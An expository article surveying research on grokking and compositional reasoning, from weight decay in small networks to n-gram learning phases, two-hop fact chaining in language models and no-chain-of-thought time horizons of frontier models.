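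A likely reason is that the mirror-image shortcut doesn't work in Ali's task. Applying two random permutations in the opposite order usually gives a different result, so treating mirrored pairs alike would produce many training errors. Small starting weights may be most useful when the data allow a shortcut, though no experiment has tested this directly.

Starting weights alone also weren't enough. Ali's networks stayed at chance on unseen pairs without weight decay at every size tested, and with too much weight decay at moderate and large sizes.

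The timing of weight decay mattered as well. Ali applied it for only 5,000 steps of a 20,000-step run, at four times the usual strength to keep the total constant. With the best timing, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 93%, about the same as with constant weight decay, but applying it only during the first or the last 5,000 steps left accuracy at chance. On modular arithmetic, however, constant weight decay led to grokking about five times faster than decay limited to one period.

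### A shorter delay or a different solution?

More training questions clearly help a network learn to compose sooner. In Yao's three-step task, the network trained on 400,000 questions reached 100% accuracy by step 5,000. With 200,000 questions, accuracy was only 10% at that point but later rose to about 95%. With 100,000, it was still about 5% when training ended at step 20,000. That network may have been learning to compose more slowly, or it may have been learning a different solution.

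The variety of distances in Kawata's task changes the solution itself, at least in the simplified network, because the theory compares networks after the same two training steps. The evidence is less certain for composition equivalence. Pruthi's answer-only networks stayed at 0% on new sequences of lookup tables for about 20,000 training steps, but other networks have started to generalise much later than that.

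The training objective also appears to change the final solution. In the largest world that Detkov and Thomson tested with the rule that R undoes L, next-state training reached only 0.1% accuracy after 300,000 steps, while compositional training reached 97% in half as many. The linear argument suggests that more time would not help, because next-state training never rewards the model for learning the rule. Compositional training makes the rule learnable, but the network still takes much longer to infer missing transitions than to fit the ones it sees.

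It is harder to tell whether starting weights determine which solution a network reaches or only how long it takes to reach the compositional one. In the experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, networks with larger starting weights gave the mirror-image answer at the end of training, but the larger weights may only have postponed the compositional answer, as they postpone generalisation in Lyu's theory. The researchers also reduced the learning rate towards the end of each run, which would have made a late change less likely. Training these networks for much longer at a constant learning rate would test whether they eventually change.

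## Does the same sequence appear in large language models?

Small experiments usually repeat a limited training set many times, sometimes thousands. Language models are first pretrained on a huge collection of text, most of them for only about one pass. Their predictions also never become perfect, because most sentences could continue in several ways. So training accuracy seldom reaches its ceiling long before held-out accuracy rises.

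When every batch of text is new, the training loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet trained on. The gap between training and test performance that defines grokking can therefore hardly appear.

A model trained in a single pass over its data also has little opportunity to memorise documents. Biderman and colleagues review evidence that models need substantial repetition before they can reproduce a passage word for word. Many passages that a model seems to have memorised after one exposure turn out to follow a template or a common pattern. But different documents can repeat the same fact. Thousands of articles may mention the same marriage in different words, so a model could still store common facts, and common combinations of facts, as ready-made answers.

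### Word frequencies come first

The clearest parallel with the small experiments is that language models learn simple statistics early. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on the last few words:

P(word | previous *n* − 1 words) = count(previous words followed by this word) / count(previous words)

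With *n* = 1, a word's *n*-gram probability is how common the word is. With *n* = 2, it depends on the one preceding word, and so on. The researchers counted sequences of one to five words in each model's training text, then tested the models on sentences that did not occur in that text.

Researchers examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In every type of model, the predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies first, then two-word frequencies, then those of longer sequences. As the predictions matched longer sequences better, they matched shorter ones less well, especially in larger models. Belrose and colleagues had already seen the first two stages in the Pythia models. The new results show that the order continues for longer sequences and also appears in two architectures other than transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

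Word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. Learning to chain two facts would barely change this figure, because it improves a model's predictions of very few words in ordinary text. The remaining 2% therefore doesn't measure how much composition contributes to what the models can do.

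Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the part of a model that predicts each token from the one before it. Like Ahuja and colleagues, they searched trained models with on/off switches, but they gave almost every weight its own switch. They trained the switches to reproduce two-token frequencies. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that encode input and output tokens) had a correlation of 0.96 with the two-token predictions, compared with 0.63 for the full model.

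This subnetwork matched the two-token frequencies best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model came closest to them. It was still there at the end of training (step 143,000), though by then it needed more weights to match the frequencies equally well. Removing it from a finished model badly damaged the model's predictions.

The early solution therefore seems to remain part of the later one, whereas the modular-addition network discarded its memorised table. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training may reuse some of these weights for subtler predictions. Their search can also find weaker two-token subnetworks in untrained models, so it may partly create the subnetworks it finds. The damage from removing the subnetwork is better evidence that the model depends on it.

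### Local grokking in a mixture-of-experts model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, argue that grokking occurs in pretraining, but at different times for different groups of data. They call this local grokking. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

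The researchers counted a training passage as memorised from step *t*\* if, at every checkpoint *t* from then on,

loss*ₜ* ≤ ε and |loss*ₜ* − loss_final| ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small thresholds. In other words, the loss had to be low and stay close to its final value. They measured generalisation by accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry, after briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions.

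They then grouped the passages by when the model had memorised them, and the test questions by when its answers had become consistently correct. They matched each group of passages with a group of questions on similar content. In the four matched pairs they show for mathematics, test accuracy rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages the model had memorised later.

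To see what changed during the delay, Li and colleagues recorded which experts each passage used in each layer. They compared these paths by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one path into another. For example, the paths 4-7-2 and 4-8-2 have a distance of 1. Early in training, most passages took nearly the same path. The paths diverged as the model memorised the passages, then became more alike again. For each passage, the routing also became more consistent from one layer to the next.

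Both measures followed test accuracy closely. Across the four subjects, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.98 for the distance between paths, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. For training loss it ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But these correlations use at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Almost any two quantities that changed steadily over that period would be strongly correlated.

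This probably shouldn't be called grokking. In the original experiments, the network kept training on the same examples while its held-out accuracy rose, but OLMoE kept reading new text, which could have improved its mathematics. A low loss also doesn't prove memorisation, since the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier work might have counted it as generalisation.

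The two curves also measure different skills, predicting web pages about mathematics and solving problems. The way the researchers grouped the questions guarantees a jump in accuracy. If a group contains the questions that the model answers correctly from a certain step onwards, its accuracy must reach 100% at that step.

The routing results suggest that a model can keep reorganising its computation after its loss on a passage has settled. But none of the tests isolates new combinations of familiar parts, so they don't show that the model has moved from a shortcut to a compositional solution.

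### Two steps with every fact in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used one of the simplest possible tests of composition. The prompt gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", then links three other people to them, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to give Bob's birth year immediately. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

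Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, ranging from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on 1 trillion tokens. They included transformers and three kinds of model that replace attention with a fixed-size running memory. When the prompt stated the requested year directly, every type of model got at least 99.1% right. When the task required the extra step, all but the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed within five percentage points of guessing.

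Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. A model could score 50% by chaining the statements in a quarter of cases and guessing among the three years in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5), or by always ruling out one wrong year and guessing between the other two. The figures come from the best of two or three learning rates, so a typical run may do worse.

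When both facts are in the prompt, the difficulty is in using the result of one search to start another. The storage explanation for failures on chained facts does not apply in the same way, because the model can find both facts in the prompt and needs no second copy in its upper layers.

The models retrieved single facts almost perfectly, but their two-step answers were still close to chance. This fits the usual order, in which networks learn parts before combinations, but the comparison is between finished models of different sizes rather than one model over time. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step examples early in pretraining, which the 64 runs did not test.

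### Composing facts from memory

Testing whether a model can chain facts stored in its weights is harder, because the training text may contain the final answer. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If it has often seen her name near "United States", it could answer correctly without working out the year. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

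Another solution is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models could not combine two newly taught facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was new and the other was a real one they already knew. For example, a model taught that an invented man's favourite painter is Picasso may be able to say where the man's favourite painter was born. One possible reason is that pretraining had already taught the model to use the real fact as a step in a longer inference.

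Karmim and colleagues could control this exposure by training on invented biographies. A model pretrained only on single facts and fine-tuned on one-step questions recalled 97% of facts about the held-out people but answered only 1% of two-step questions about them correctly. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on these two-step questions, even after fine-tuning on two-step questions about other people.

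Adding two-step sentences to pretraining helped only with the people in those sentences, and the wording mattered. The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about some of these people and tested it on the others:

| Two-step sentences in pretraining | Accuracy on two-step questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% |
| Ordinary sentences that leave it out | 54% |
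| Compact lists of relations that leave it out | 71% |
| A mixture of all these kinds and compact lists that name it | 76% |

Sentences that named the bridge entity helped little by themselves, probably because the model could predict each part from a single fact. Detkov and Thomson found something similar in artificial worlds, where networks learned the underlying rule only when training hid the middle state.

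Even the best mixture did not produce a general ability to chain facts. Accuracy on three-step questions never exceeded 2%, including for people who had appeared in two-step sentences. The additional text also caused some forgetting of single facts. In several conditions, recall of facts about the held-out people fell to between 37% and 48%, which may have contributed to the failures there. The conditions in which recall stayed high are better evidence that knowing the facts is not enough to chain them.

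Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see an entity in compositional text before it can reason about it in this way. That holds for their small models, but real documents are less tidy than invented biographies. A long article may mention a man, his wife and her birth year within a few paragraphs. The researchers leave open whether such text can replace explicit two-step sentences.

### Adding synthetic facts to real ones

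Real collections of facts may also contain too few inferred facts to favour a compositional solution. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. It has about 0.5 inferred facts per atomic fact, far below the lowest ratio that Wang and colleagues had tested, which was 3.6.

The researchers used a language model to generate more of both. For questions that compare two places, they expanded 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000, which raised the ratio to 8. For questions that chain facts, they reached a ratio of 6.25, with 800 atomic and 5,000 inferred facts. They then trained a small transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. The table gives the best of three runs on facts written as short triples, such as "Paris, country, France":

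| Type of question | OOD accuracy without added facts | ID accuracy with added facts | OOD accuracy with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison ("Are these two places in the same country?") | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Composition ("Where was this person's wife born?") | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The paper's summary gives accuracy of up to 95–100%, but out-of-distribution accuracy is that high only for comparisons. In a comparison, the network can look up both countries at the same time and then check whether they match. In a composition question, it needs the result of the first lookup before it can begin the second. This may explain the gap, because two parallel lookups can use the same stored facts in the same layers.

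The composition result resembles the one from Wang's random facts. The run was less than half as long as Wang's network needed to master even the in-distribution questions, so the flat out-of-distribution curve alone doesn't rule out a later rise.

Some of the added facts were false, but according to Abramov and colleagues, even these could help the network learn to reason. When the network read full paragraphs of ordinary prose instead of triples, however, it learned the comparison task more slowly and improved only modestly on OOD questions. The experiment shows that a better ratio can help with real facts, but it does not show that adding such data would make a large language model compose facts in general.

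### Immediate answers and written steps

These failures all occur when a model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. When it does write them out, each word becomes new input to its first layer. Once it has written "Michelle", it can look up her birth year as if someone had asked about her directly.

Frontier models of late 2026 can carry out long chains of reasoning in this way. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a model fails to chain two facts silently, that is therefore no evidence that it can't do so in writing, and success in writing doesn't show that a single pass through the network can combine the facts.

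Models have also quickly become better at answering immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability with a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes in 2026, and the horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

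In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a much larger step. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the same tests and told it to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning. Some of the results were:

| Test, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups chained over several steps | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
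| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

GPT-6 Astra made no errors on the lookup test even with ten steps, so near-chance results on two-step questions at 8 billion parameters don't predict what the largest models can do. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is inexact, however, because the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a different instruction, which was better at getting it to answer immediately.

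They put its 50% time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate depends heavily on an assumption. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and there were too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. From the real short-answer tests alone, the estimate was 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. The fitted curve for a task that takes a person *t* minutes is approximately

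P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/18.7)^0.55)

The curve falls slowly, from an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 1.5 minutes to about 34% on tasks of an hour. A single time horizon therefore leaves out a lot of variation. For example, the model solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles, though these are much shorter than many tasks it can do.

An immediate answer can also involve more computation than it appears to. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions for computation before it answers.

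These scores describe a finished model, so they can't show whether it relied on shortcuts before it learned to compose, or whether that change came late in training. Showing this would require testing the same model repeatedly during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues ran such tests, but did not look for earlier shortcuts.
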